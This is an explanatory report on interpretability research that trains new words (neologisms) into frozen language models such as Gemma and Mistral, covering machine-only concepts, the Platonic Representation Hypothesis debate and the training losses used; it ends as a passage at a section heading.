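# Coining new words for concepts inside AI models

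## What is a machine concept, and why might it have no name?

Coining words for concepts inside AI models is an idea from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. It mainly concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, and nobody specifies in advance which distinctions it should draw. Some of the distinctions it learns resemble human ideas, but others may correspond to nothing that people have a word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that researchers should respond by inventing words, some to convey human ideas to models and others to convey models' ideas to people.

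### From text to internal activity

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token in the vocabulary at its input by a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings are the columns of a table called the embedding matrix. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, write the look-up of a token's embedding as *h* = *Ex*, where *E* is the matrix, *x* is a list with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else, and *h* is the column that the multiplication selects.

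The embeddings then pass through the layers of a Transformer, the design that most current language models share. For each token, a layer computes a new list of numbers from the token's current list and the lists of earlier tokens. The word "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank", but after a few layers its numbers differ because the preceding word has influenced them. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activity. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

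The model's parameters are the entries of the embedding matrix and the numbers that determine how each layer turns one list into the next. Training adjusts them in small steps to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. In a frozen model, researchers keep all the existing parameters fixed while they train something new, such as one extra column in the embedding matrix. One advantage is that the computation and the resulting probabilities stay the same as long as the new token does not appear in the input.

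### Features and concepts

At any one layer, a model's activity for a single token is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a direction or pattern in this activity that represents something in the model's input or output. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an older method of Been Kim's, illustrates how researchers look for features. As AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes it, researchers collect pictures that show something they have a word for, such as "striped", and run them through an image-recognition network. They derive a vector for "striped" from the network's activity on those pictures, and can then check whether the network's prediction of "zebra" is sensitive to that vector.

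"Concept" is a much less settled term. Philosophers have given many different accounts of what concepts are, according to *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (2024). Researchers who study machines need a definition they can test. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge". Knowledge here means information that helps with some task, as knowing what a beak is helps a person identify birds, and a unit contains nothing irrelevant. The test is whether the concept transfers, meaning that another program or a person can learn it and then do better at the task. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues use a broader definition that includes equivalence classes (sets of things that a mind or machine treats as the same), evaluations and skills.

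In this report, a machine concept is a regularity that a model represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. The definition includes use because a network's activity may contain information that doesn't affect its output. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to show that a concept influences a prediction than to show that it is present.

A clear feature in a model may only partly overlap with the human concept it is named after. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity followed, reasonably well, whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this was not a bad label at first glance, but they expect the unit to differ from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet described. They would rather give it its own label, "sentiment" with a small M for machine.

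A concept may also have no single matching feature. Schut and colleagues assume that concepts lie along straight directions in a network's activity. They call this a strong assumption, though one with a surprising amount of empirical support, and accept that they may miss concepts with a more complicated form. Some of the chess concepts they were looking for appear only over a sequence of moves that serves a plan. The position paper goes further and claims that people would need endlessly many concepts to understand language models, so no finite list of features could cover them. This is an assertion about the complexity of the world, not an experimental result, but if it is right, even a complete inventory of a model's features would leave many of its concepts undescribed.

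### Two overlapping sets

In a 2022 keynote at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Kim set out the picture behind much of this work. It has two partly overlapping circles. H contains the concepts humans have representations for, and M contains those machines have representations for. Some concepts are therefore shared, some belong only to humans (H − M) and some belong only to machines (M − H). Kim wanted a language that would enlarge the overlap. According to AIhub, she expected that it would probably not resemble any human language, and that different kinds of task would need different languages. The 2025 proposal is more modest, since it keeps English and adds a few words.

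Chess has good examples of the overlap between human and machine concepts. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it could not have copied human ideas. Kim and her collaborators nevertheless found human chess concepts in its network, such as whether a player can capture the queen and whether the opponent is in check. Hewitt and colleagues mention king safety as another.

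The human-only region is hard to fill. In a Stanford lecture, *Model Interpretability & Editing*, Kim (2023) placed "this dog is fluffy" in the human circle. This clearly belongs to humans alone when the machine is AlphaZero, which has processed only chess positions. But a language model has processed a lot of writing about fluffy dogs, and it is hard to name a human concept of which it has no trace. Its version may still differ from the human one. In another talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim draws a comparison with the Korean word *jeong*, an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. She says that explaining the word properly to a foreigner would require explaining a good deal of Korean culture. She expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, because they do not share even basic things like having a family or wanting to survive.

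The diagram doesn't show that the contents of its circles depend on which people and which machine one has in mind. *Jeong* lies inside the circle for Koreans and outside it for most other people, and a grandmaster's circle contains chess ideas that a beginner's does not.

### Move 37

The standard example for the machine-only region comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that the program's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that commentators at first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. According to Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Lee spent more than 12 minutes on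 his reply, and the engineers who examined the program's calculations estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have had a general concept, some pattern it recognised on the board, that led to the move and that people have yet to understand. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim says that players can perhaps account for the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but do not quite know how to generalise it. This suggests that they lack the concept, because a player who had it would know in which other positions to do something similar.

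Move 37 works better as an illustration than as evidence. The long odds prove little, because Google DeepMind gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win it, and nobody takes that move as a sign that Lee had a concept foreign to human beings. The type of move was not new either. It was a "shoulder hit", a recognised way of holding back an opponent's influence before it grows, as the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun explains in *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’* (2026), but no professional would have played it at that moment. If AlphaGo did have a concept that people lacked, it was probably one about timing. The program had also learned from the games of human experts before it began playing against itself.

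There may also have been no general concept behind the move. Schut and colleagues list several sources of superhuman performance: pure computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet possess. AlphaGo combined its neural networks with a search through possible continuations, and a program that searches well enough can find a strong move in a particular position without relying on a general concept. A single move cannot show which explanation is correct. The chess study by Schut and colleagues is a more direct test, because they extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

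### Why a concept may lack a name

People name the things they need to discuss with one another. Chess players have the words "fork" and "pin" because they go over games together and would otherwise have to describe the same arrangements of pieces repeatedly. "Doomscrolling" came into use when enough people wanted to talk about the habit. A model's internal distinctions, however, survive training if they help the model predict text or earn reward, whether or not people could use them in conversation. In a blog post, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt attributes the complexity of machine concepts to trillions of tokens of training text, diverse signals from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and quirks in how engineers build the models.

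A machine concept can lack a name for two reasons. People may not have the concept, as some suppose of AlphaGo's move 37. Or they may have it, or recognise it at once from examples, but never have had reason to coin a word for it. English has no single word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, the warmth and cosiness of good company, although English speakers know the experience. The second case gets less attention, but it is easier to remedy with a new word, because people only have to attach a label to something familiar.

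### Two directions of coinage

Hewitt and colleagues distinguish words that teach a human concept to a model from words that help people understand a machine concept. For the first kind, they trained one word to convey that an answer must meet a required length and another to ask for varied answers. For the second kind, they had Gemma, a small language model from Google, score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scored and lowest-scored answers.

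The training procedure is nearly the same in both cases. It rests on the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics associated with J. R. Firth, which holds that a word's meaning shows in the contexts where it occurs. On this view, if a new token appears only in requests that are answered in a single sentence, the token means roughly "single-sentence".

It is much easier to judge whether a new word works when it names a human concept. Someone who wants longer answers knows what "longer" means and can count the words. With a machine concept, a new word may reliably change what the model does even though the person using it cannot say what they have asked for. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a word lets people refer to a concept concisely, but that understanding the concept is a separate problem.

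Researchers can also narrow the gap by changing the machine. Google DeepMind (2025) did this with vision models by training a teacher model on a dataset called THINGS, using it to produce a large set of similarity judgements about images, and training a student model on those judgements. The student's internal representations moved together or apart to match the levels of similarity by which people organise objects. This makes the model's categories more human, whereas adding a new word to a frozen model is an attempt to refer to its existing categories without changing them.

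### Learned words and coined terms

Hewitt and his co-authors call the product of their training a "neologism" in both of their 2025 papers. A neologism is ordinarily a new word that people have started to use, and the two are easily confused.

A learned word is a new token whose embedding researchers have trained to stand for a concept. The embedding is one column of numbers in one model's embedding matrix. The word's spelling is arbitrary. In the position paper, the word for length appears as a marked form of "ensure" only for legibility, and it has no connection to the English verb. In the set-up that Hewitt and colleagues used for their later experiments, the model can respond to the learned word as input but cannot write it, because its output still comes from the old vocabulary.

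A coined term is a new word that people use among themselves, such as "gene" or "doomscrolling". It is a shared habit among speakers and needs no vector. A learned word would become a coined term only if people worked out when it applies, used it the same way, and found it useful enough to keep.

A new word that works for people may not work for a model, or the reverse. People readily adopt words that models then handle badly. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that replacing a single word with a new word of almost the same meaning nearly halved machine translation performance, on average. A learned word may control a model well even if people have never used it to communicate with each other. Concepts can also pass from a machine to people without a new word. Schut and colleagues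 thought that communicating machine-only concepts might require new language, but they avoided the need for it by showing chess grandmasters example positions and relying on them to work out the pattern.

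## Why coin new words instead of describing concepts in existing ones?

In a position paper for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding a model and controlling it as a single problem of communication, in which people need to tell a model precisely what they want and find out what it has learned. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and don't try to prove it.

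### The case for new words

If the premise is right, researchers who want to discuss a machine concept have to either describe it afresh each time or borrow a human word that only roughly fits. A new word gives them a short way to refer to the concept while they are still working out what it is.

Researchers also have to choose a level of detail. The most detailed description is the full calculation by which a network turns an input into an output. Researchers already have this for any model whose parameters they hold, but nobody considers it enough for understanding. A very general statement, such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage", may be true but does little to help people control the program or decide when to trust it. Hewitt and colleagues think words tend to settle at a useful level between the two. A word for the exact position of the chairs around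 one person's table would rarely be used, and a word like "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little.

Confirmation bias is another problem, because researchers enjoy finding human-like ideas inside networks and may see them where they are not. Hewitt and colleagues ask why safety teams at leading AI companies are not already using earlier methods, if those methods really located a model's concept of safety. This is suggestive at most, because a company might have a correct method and still find it easier to collect more training data. They propose the same remedy as for the "sentiment neuron", which is to give whatever researchers find a separate label. But these labels are still English words with a small letter attached, and readers can easily overlook the letter.

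Unlike a list of numbers, a word can also be used in a sentence. Suppose a model's idea of a good answer matches the human one except that it favours length. With a word for the model's idea, a user could ask for a short answer that is good in that sense, then check whether the result is both good and short. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this does not settle whether an explanation reflects what happens inside a model. They count a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful.

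### Conditions for a successful word

Most new words disappear. According to Hewitt and colleagues, those that last are general enough to reuse in many situations and specific enough to be informative. These requirements conflict, and successful words balance them differently. For example, "doomscroll" is fairly precise, while "vibe" is vague.

The concept must also be within the learner's reach. Hewitt and colleagues take this condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help from a teacher or a more capable peer. A word for something far beyond that zone would be useless to them. Schut and colleagues chose world champions as the pupils in their chess study because they were the people most likely to grasp AlphaZero's ideas.

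Coined terms survive among people under these conditions, but a learned word goes through no such selection, because researchers choose the examples and training finds an embedding that fits them. The embedding could fit the examples well and still stand for something too narrow to reuse or too strange for anyone to learn.

### Will larger models converge on human concepts?

Hewitt and colleagues answer four opposing views. The most optimistic is that the problem will disappear as larger models and more data eliminate the concepts that people and models don't share. Within a few years, language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing poems, code and emails, which suggests that the number of shared concepts has grown quickly.

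The best-known theory of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. It predicts that neural networks will approach a common representation of the world as they grow, whether they learn from text, images or sound (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026). One could extend this to people. If learning about the same world leads every good learner towards the same representation, and the brain is a good learner, models should end up with concepts close to ours. But Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out, and their main evidence compares models with other models.

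That evidence came from 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. For each image, Huh and colleagues found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours were the same in both models. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of neighbours, the score for one item is |*A* ∩ *B*| / 10, and the overall score is the average. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. The score was higher for more capable language models.

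Several groups re-examined this result in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) noticed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wider models, which use more numbers per item, get higher scores by chance, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between language ability and CKA, a global measure that compares all the similarities between items at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge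 on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the agreement about neighbours is strong. With only 1,024 items, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two models can agree because there is nothing better to choose. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Richer captions helped, but the gains levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. The upward trend also flattened for recent language models when the researchers measured the models' ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

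*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how strict the tests are. Two models can agree about which items are neighbours and still disagree about distances, and the same neighbour test becomes finer as the collection grows. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for picking the best layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected global score still rose with the size of the language model, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) had argued that models do share a global structure, based on spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the links the models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly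 repeat the local result.

Vision and language models still agree broadly, but much less on detail. Among language models, agreement on fine detail depends heavily on how it is measured. Koepke and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between six language models in how they ordered captions within a category. But *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), which used web text and a different score, reports about 0.10 for the closest neighbours and about 0.53 overall.

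None of this directly answers the question about people, on which the evidence is more limited. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Mandarin words on ten qualities such as motion, time and emotion. The larger models were closer to people on most qualities, but not significantly closer on emotion and animacy. None of the five models is current, and the analysis ranked them from 1 to 5 instead of using their actual sizes. For smaller open models, *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) reports that larger models agree more with people when asked which words are similar, but that their internal representations show no such trend. *ExpertLens* (2025) likewise reports that the internal representations of models with one billion and 12 billion parameters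 match human judgements of similarity to almost the same degree.

All three studies start from human words and judgements, so they can show how many human concepts a model shares, but they can't detect concepts that only the model has. A larger model could match people more closely on every familiar word and still acquire more distinctions that nobody has a word for.

Hewitt and colleagues make two other arguments in their rebuttal. The first is that people cannot make sense of adversarial examples, inputs in which a meaningless change, even to one word of a prompt, drastically alters the response. The second is that the gap between human and machine concepts should widen as machines become better than people at more tasks, because machines will be doing things people don't know how to do. The adversarial examples do show that current models respond to regularities that mean nothing to people.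 The second argument is weaker, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic without having any concepts foreign to people. If models converged, coining words might even be more worthwhile, because a word for a concept in one model would probably apply to a similar concept in the next.

### Are existing words enough?

A more conservative opponent accepts that machine concepts are unfamiliar but denies that they need new words. People can describe something they have never seen by combining words they know, and much of science reaches its readers this way. On this view, researchers need a good method for translating a model's concepts into ordinary sentences. The opponent can also ask in what sense people understand a concept if they coin a word for it but cannot describe it.

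Hewitt and colleagues allow that it may be possible to describe any concept in natural language, although the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue that long descriptions make communication difficult. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

This is a good reason to have short names, but it does not show that understanding AI is impossible with existing words, as the title of the position paper claims. It also doesn't show that anyone has to train an embedding. A user who has a description can put it at the top of a prompt, give it an invented name and use that name from then on. Training is most useful where researchers have examples of a concept but no description. Hewitt makes a stronger claim in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, where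 he writes that human languages in their present form are inadequate for the task. Researchers can test this claim about what existing words can express by comparing learned words with ordinary descriptions.

### Complete maps and exact mechanisms

Other researchers would focus on the network itself. Some hope for an exhaustive map that lists every feature in a model, what it does and how it connects to the others. Such a map is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone guessing in advance which concepts matter. If a model had a feature for deceiving its users, a complete map would include it even if nobody had thought to look for it.

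Hewitt and colleagues reply that the work of mapping a model grows too quickly as models get larger, and that a complete map might not bring understanding anyway. They point to the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists have fully mapped without being able to explain the animal satisfactorily. The comparison is a little unfair, because a wiring diagram does not record what the worm's neurons are doing, whereas researchers can read every number in an artificial network and change any of them to see what happens. The objection about scale also depends on future tools, since software could do much of the mapping. The need for words is harder to avoid. Each entry in the map needs a label that a person can read, and if the label is a familiar human word, the problem of confirmation bias comes back.

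Some researchers take a stricter position, rejecting abstraction and trying to reverse-engineer a network as exactly as possible. This is particularly appealing for safety, because any summary leaves something out, and the omitted part might contain the rare case in which a model behaves dangerously. Hewitt and colleagues ask where exactness should stop. One could describe a model by its layers, its units, the code that runs it, the silicon of the chips or the atoms in the silicon, and nobody thinks describing the atoms would help. They add that people may be unable to understand the components found this way, and that looking for human concepts inside a machine does not convey new concepts from people to machines or from machines to people.

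The regress from layers to atoms refutes only the most literal version of the view. A more moderate opponent could choose one level, such as features and their connections, and require the account to predict the model's behaviour at that level with very little error. A word doesn't have to meet this standard. It can be useful in conversation while covering several different mechanisms, and its users might never notice. This hardly matters for everyday requests, but it would matter a great deal to someone trying to rule out a dangerous behaviour.

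### Three demonstration words

The position paper tests the idea in a small trial on Gemma 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. In each experiment, Hewitt and colleagues added one token, initialized its embedding as a copy of the embedding for "ensure", and trained only the new embedding. They trained on instructions from the public LIMA dataset, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one when the new word appeared in the prompt.

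For the length word, the researchers used 700 instructions and two target ranges, 400 to 600 words and 600 to 1,000 words. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, wrote a first answer to each instruction. The researchers measured it and told Gemini how many words to add or remove, repeating this until the length was right. They used the final version as the preferred answer and the first version as the rejected one. In the prompts, the new word replaced "ensure" in "ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words".

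On new instructions, plain Gemma never produced an answer of the required length. With the learned word, many more answers fell within the range. When asked for a tiramisu recipe of 600 to 1,000 words, plain Gemma wrote too little, while Gemma with the learned word reached the target. The longer recipe isn't better, though. It lists ladyfingers but never uses them, and it fills space with tips and a troubleshooting section. The experiment shows that a small model met a length requirement more often when given the learned word than when asked in English. It doesn't show that English is inadequate in general, because Gemini produced the training answers by following corrections in ordinary words.

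For the diversity word, Gemini was given up to four earlier answers to an instruction and wrote a different one. The new answer was labeled as preferred and the one just before it as rejected. Hewitt and colleagues then tested the word on a game unrelated to the training data, in which Gemma repeatedly guessed a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would succeed within 10 guesses 69% of the time and within 40 guesses more than 99% of the time. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of success even with 100 guesses. With the word, its guesses were more varied and its chance of success was substantially higher. Hewitt and colleagues did not report whether asking for an unusual or random number in ordinary English would have worked as well.

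Only the third word, for what Gemma itself rates as good, concerns a machine concept, since length and diversity are human concepts. For each of 50 instructions, Gemma scored seven of its own answers from 1 to 5. Hewitt and colleagues used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the preferred and rejected ones, and dropped any instruction where all seven scores were equal. They trained the word in the sentence "Give me a response you think is good", with the new token in place of "good".

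When Hewitt and colleagues asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma's answer was effusive and richly worded. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients, although the training had included no negated requests. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 for 50 "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for 50 "extremely not good" ones. The difference is in the right direction, but they report no average for answers to requests without the learned word, or with the ordinary word "good" in its place. Gemma also strongly tends to give anything a 4, so 3.8 may be no better than its usual score, and Gemma may have learned more about what to avoid than about what to aim for.

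The clearest finding about Gemma's standards is that it gives lower scores to answers that refuse a request or dispute a question's premise, even when they are right to do so. One instruction asked why the stock market was not falling despite bad news. An answer that called the premise incorrect scored 3, while a vaguer one about correlation and causation scored 4. Hewitt and colleagues could see this pattern in the scored answers before they trained any word on them, and described it in ordinary English.

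## How is a new word taught to a model?

The three demonstration words came from an early version of neologism learning, which adds a new token to a frozen model and trains only that token's embedding. Hewitt and colleagues presented a more systematic version at ICLR 2026. They trained words for it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a newer Gemma model with about four billion parameters.

### Earlier methods

The central step is to freeze most of the network and adjust only the weights that belong to the new word. This step is older than the method's name, and *CoLLEGe* (Teehan, Lake and Ren, 2024) describes Lampinen and McClelland using it in 2017.

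In 2019 Keskar and colleagues trained a language model called CTRL on texts that each began with a control code for their source or style, so that users could later ask for that style by typing the code. Africa and Holmes (2026) point out in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that such tokens acquire their meaning while the whole model is being trained. Neologism learning instead adds a word to a model that has already been trained.

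Soft prompts, from 2021, also leave the model frozen, but researchers put the trained vectors in front of every input, and nobody is meant to read them or use them in a sentence. Textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues introduced for image generators in 2022, is more like teaching a new word. They used a few pictures of a particular object, such as someone's toy, to train the vector of a placeholder word. A user could then put that word into a request for a painting of the toy.

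To avoid a separate round of training for every word, Teehan and colleagues trained an extra module that generates an embedding for an unfamiliar word from one or a few sentences containing it. They trained the module on ordinary text in which known words had been replaced with a new token, so they could compare the result with the model's behaviour on the real word. On fill-in-the-blank questions in the style of the GRE, an American admissions test, the module reached 35% accuracy from a single example sentence. Training the token's vector directly reached only 6.8%, even with four sentences. A few sentences were too little for direct training in that test, and neologism learning uses hundreds or thousands of examples.

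### Adding the token

For Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the new column in the embedding matrix holds 4,096 numbers. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* compares this with LoRA, a common way of adapting a model by adding small matrices to its layers. In the same experiment, LoRA trained 3,407,872 numbers, 832 times as many. The difference in training time was much smaller, probably because training a word still means running the whole model and passing corrections back through every layer to the input. One pass through the data took about 50 minutes for the word "~short" and about 80 for LoRA.

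The column needs starting values. These can be random, but researchers usually copy the embedding of an existing word, which is at least a vector the frozen layers already handle. In their ICLR paper, Hewitt and colleagues used "accurate" as the starting point for three words about length, and "single" for four words about flattery, refusals, wrong answers and heavy use of "like". The Mistral experiment used "general", and Africa and Holmes used "thing".

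A new word should start as a copy of a word unrelated to the concept. If a word for short answers began as a copy of "short", it would work before training, so nobody could tell what the examples had added. Even an unrelated starting word may leave traces. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the "like" word, which began as a copy of "single", it gave "solitary" and "lone".

### Building the examples

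As in the first trial, each request comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Hewitt and colleagues took 700 questions from the LIMA dataset and had a stronger model answer each three times under an added instruction, which gave 2,100 examples per word. The instruction for short answers was "Be as concise as possible." The one for single-sentence answers was much longer and promised a $5,000 tip. They used Gemma's default responses as the rejected answers.

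They then replaced the instruction with the new word. For example, "How do I get promoted?" became "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer." The English description that produced the answers never appears in the training data, so the model has to learn the word's meaning from the contrast between the answers.

The quality of the contrast therefore matters. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a whole model on pairs of answers. When GPT-4 Turbo made the pairs by lightly revising the model's own answers, training improved the model's best score on a set of hard questions by 7.65 percentage points. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote fresh answers instead, the same training made the model worse, because the answers in each pair differed in many irrelevant ways.

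In Hewitt and colleagues' pairs for the seven simple concepts, a stronger model wrote the chosen answers and Gemma wrote the rejected ones, so a word for short answers could also pick up some of the stronger model's style. A single vector has less room for this than a whole model, but the risk remains. For five further concepts, including references to islands and forms of the word "write", Gemma wrote both answers, one with a description of the concept in the prompt and one without.

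### One step of training

The simplest objective is the likelihood loss. For a request *x* and a chosen answer *y*⁺, it is

*L* = −log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*),

where *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give this answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Training averages the loss over all the examples and adjusts the new column to reduce it.

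A toy model shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the new word's embedding has only two numbers, *e*₁ and *e*₂, and that the rest of the model is a fixed readout that scores two possible answers:

- score of the short answer = 2*e*₁ + *e*₂
- score of the long answer = *e*₁ + 3*e*₂

The probability of the short answer is 1 / (1 + exp(long score − short score)). Suppose the embedding starts as a copy of another word's embedding, (1, 1). The short score is then 3 and the long score is 4, so the probability of the short answer is 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27 and the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31.

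The gradient gives the change in the loss for a small change in each number. Here it equals −(1 − 0.27) times the difference between the two rows of the readout, (2, 1) − (1, 3) = (1, −2). That gives (−0.73, 1.46). Training moves the embedding against the gradient, and with a step size of 0.5 the new embedding is

(1 + 0.5 × 0.73, 1 − 0.5 × 1.46) = (1.37, 0.27).

The readout has not changed, but the scores are now 3.01 and 2.18. The probability of the short answer has risen to 0.70 and the loss has dropped to 0.36.

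In a real model, the readout is the whole Transformer and the embedding has thousands of numbers, so software has to compute the gradient by working backward through the layers. It also has to find one vector that works for all the requests.

### The preference loss

The likelihood loss ignores the rejected answers. Hewitt and colleagues got better results with APO-up, which uses both. It belongs to a family of losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. These losses compare the model with a fixed copy of itself from before training. If *p*₀ is the probability under that copy, the reward of an answer *y* is

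*R*(*y*) = β log( *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*) ).

The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The constant β sets the scale, and the Mistral experiment used 0.2. With *y*⁻ for the rejected answer, APO-up is

*L* = −log σ( *R*(*y*⁺) − *R*(*y*⁻) ) − log σ( *R*(*y*⁺) ),

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

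The first term is the DPO loss, which falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. This can happen even when the chosen answer itself becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the chosen answer from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 70% to 10%. The first term improves, although the new word has made the chosen answer half as likely as before and a third answer now has most of the probability. The second term gets worse in this case because it depends only on whether the chosen answer has become more likely. A new word should make the chosen answers more likely even when they are bad ones, as they are for the wrong-answer word.

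In Hewitt and colleagues' comparison, the likelihood loss did about as well as APO-up at teaching words for short and single-sentence answers and slightly better for wrong answers, but much worse for flattery and the use of "like".

The formula printed in their preprint contains what is almost certainly a sign error. Written out in full, the difference between the two rewards in the first term is

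β log( *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) − β log( *p*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ).

The preprint has a plus sign before the second logarithm, but the definitions of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give a minus sign. The Mistral experiment, which followed the same recipe, also has a minus sign.

If the error were also in the code, it would change how strongly the first term pushes the new embedding for any one example, but not the direction of the push, because the second logarithm doesn't depend on the embedding. In the toy example, with β at 0.2, the weight on this push would start at 0.60 instead of 0.50. The effect could be larger for long answers, because the log-probabilities of two long texts can easily differ by 20 or more. With a difference of 20 in favour of the rejected answer, the weight would start near 1 instead of 0.5 and stay there until training had almost reversed the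 model's original preference.

### Templates and vector length

A word trained only in the sentence "Give me a ~short answer" may work poorly in other sentences. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also trained some words with ten different phrasings, such as "Craft a reply to the following that embodies the concept of ~short". They added six negated phrasings, such as "Give me a not ~short answer", for which they swapped the chosen and rejected answers so that the default response became the right one. Words trained this way worked better when the researchers rephrased the request. But training also generally ran for ten times as many steps, so the variety of phrasings may not fully explain the improvement.

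Training also tends to make the new vector unusually long. The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Hewitt and colleagues worried that the model might behave strangely when given a vector much longer than those of ordinary words, so they tried adding a penalty to the loss, 0.1 × max(‖*e*‖ − 1, 0), which is zero until the length of the embedding *e* exceeds 1 and then grows in proportion to the excess. The penalty generally improved results somewhat with varied phrasings, but not for plain requests that combined two new words. Africa and Holmes replaced the fixed limit of 1 with the median length of the embeddings in the model's own vocabulary, which makes the penalty easier to apply to different models.

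Teehan and colleagues also found overlong vectors, and suspected that their training data was the cause. Every example contained the new token, so a very long vector was an easy way to make the model produce it. They added examples without the token. Their explanation cannot fully explain the overlong vectors for the Gemma words, because Gemma cannot produce those words.

### Should the model be able to write the word?

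Hewitt and colleagues gave each new word only an input vector. To write a word, a model also needs an output vector, which it uses to calculate how likely that word is to come next. Some models use the same list of numbers for both vectors, and others use separate lists.

The Mistral experiment allowed the model to output the new word, but none of the training answers contained it. When the researchers asked Mistral to describe "~kidmode", a word for answers suited to schoolchildren, it sometimes produced non-words such as "poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts at "~kidmode", which the model had never been trained to write. Africa and Holmes trained an output vector alongside the input vector, so that the word could appear in the training answers. Together, the two vectors take up about 20 kilobytes.

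### Questions about the word

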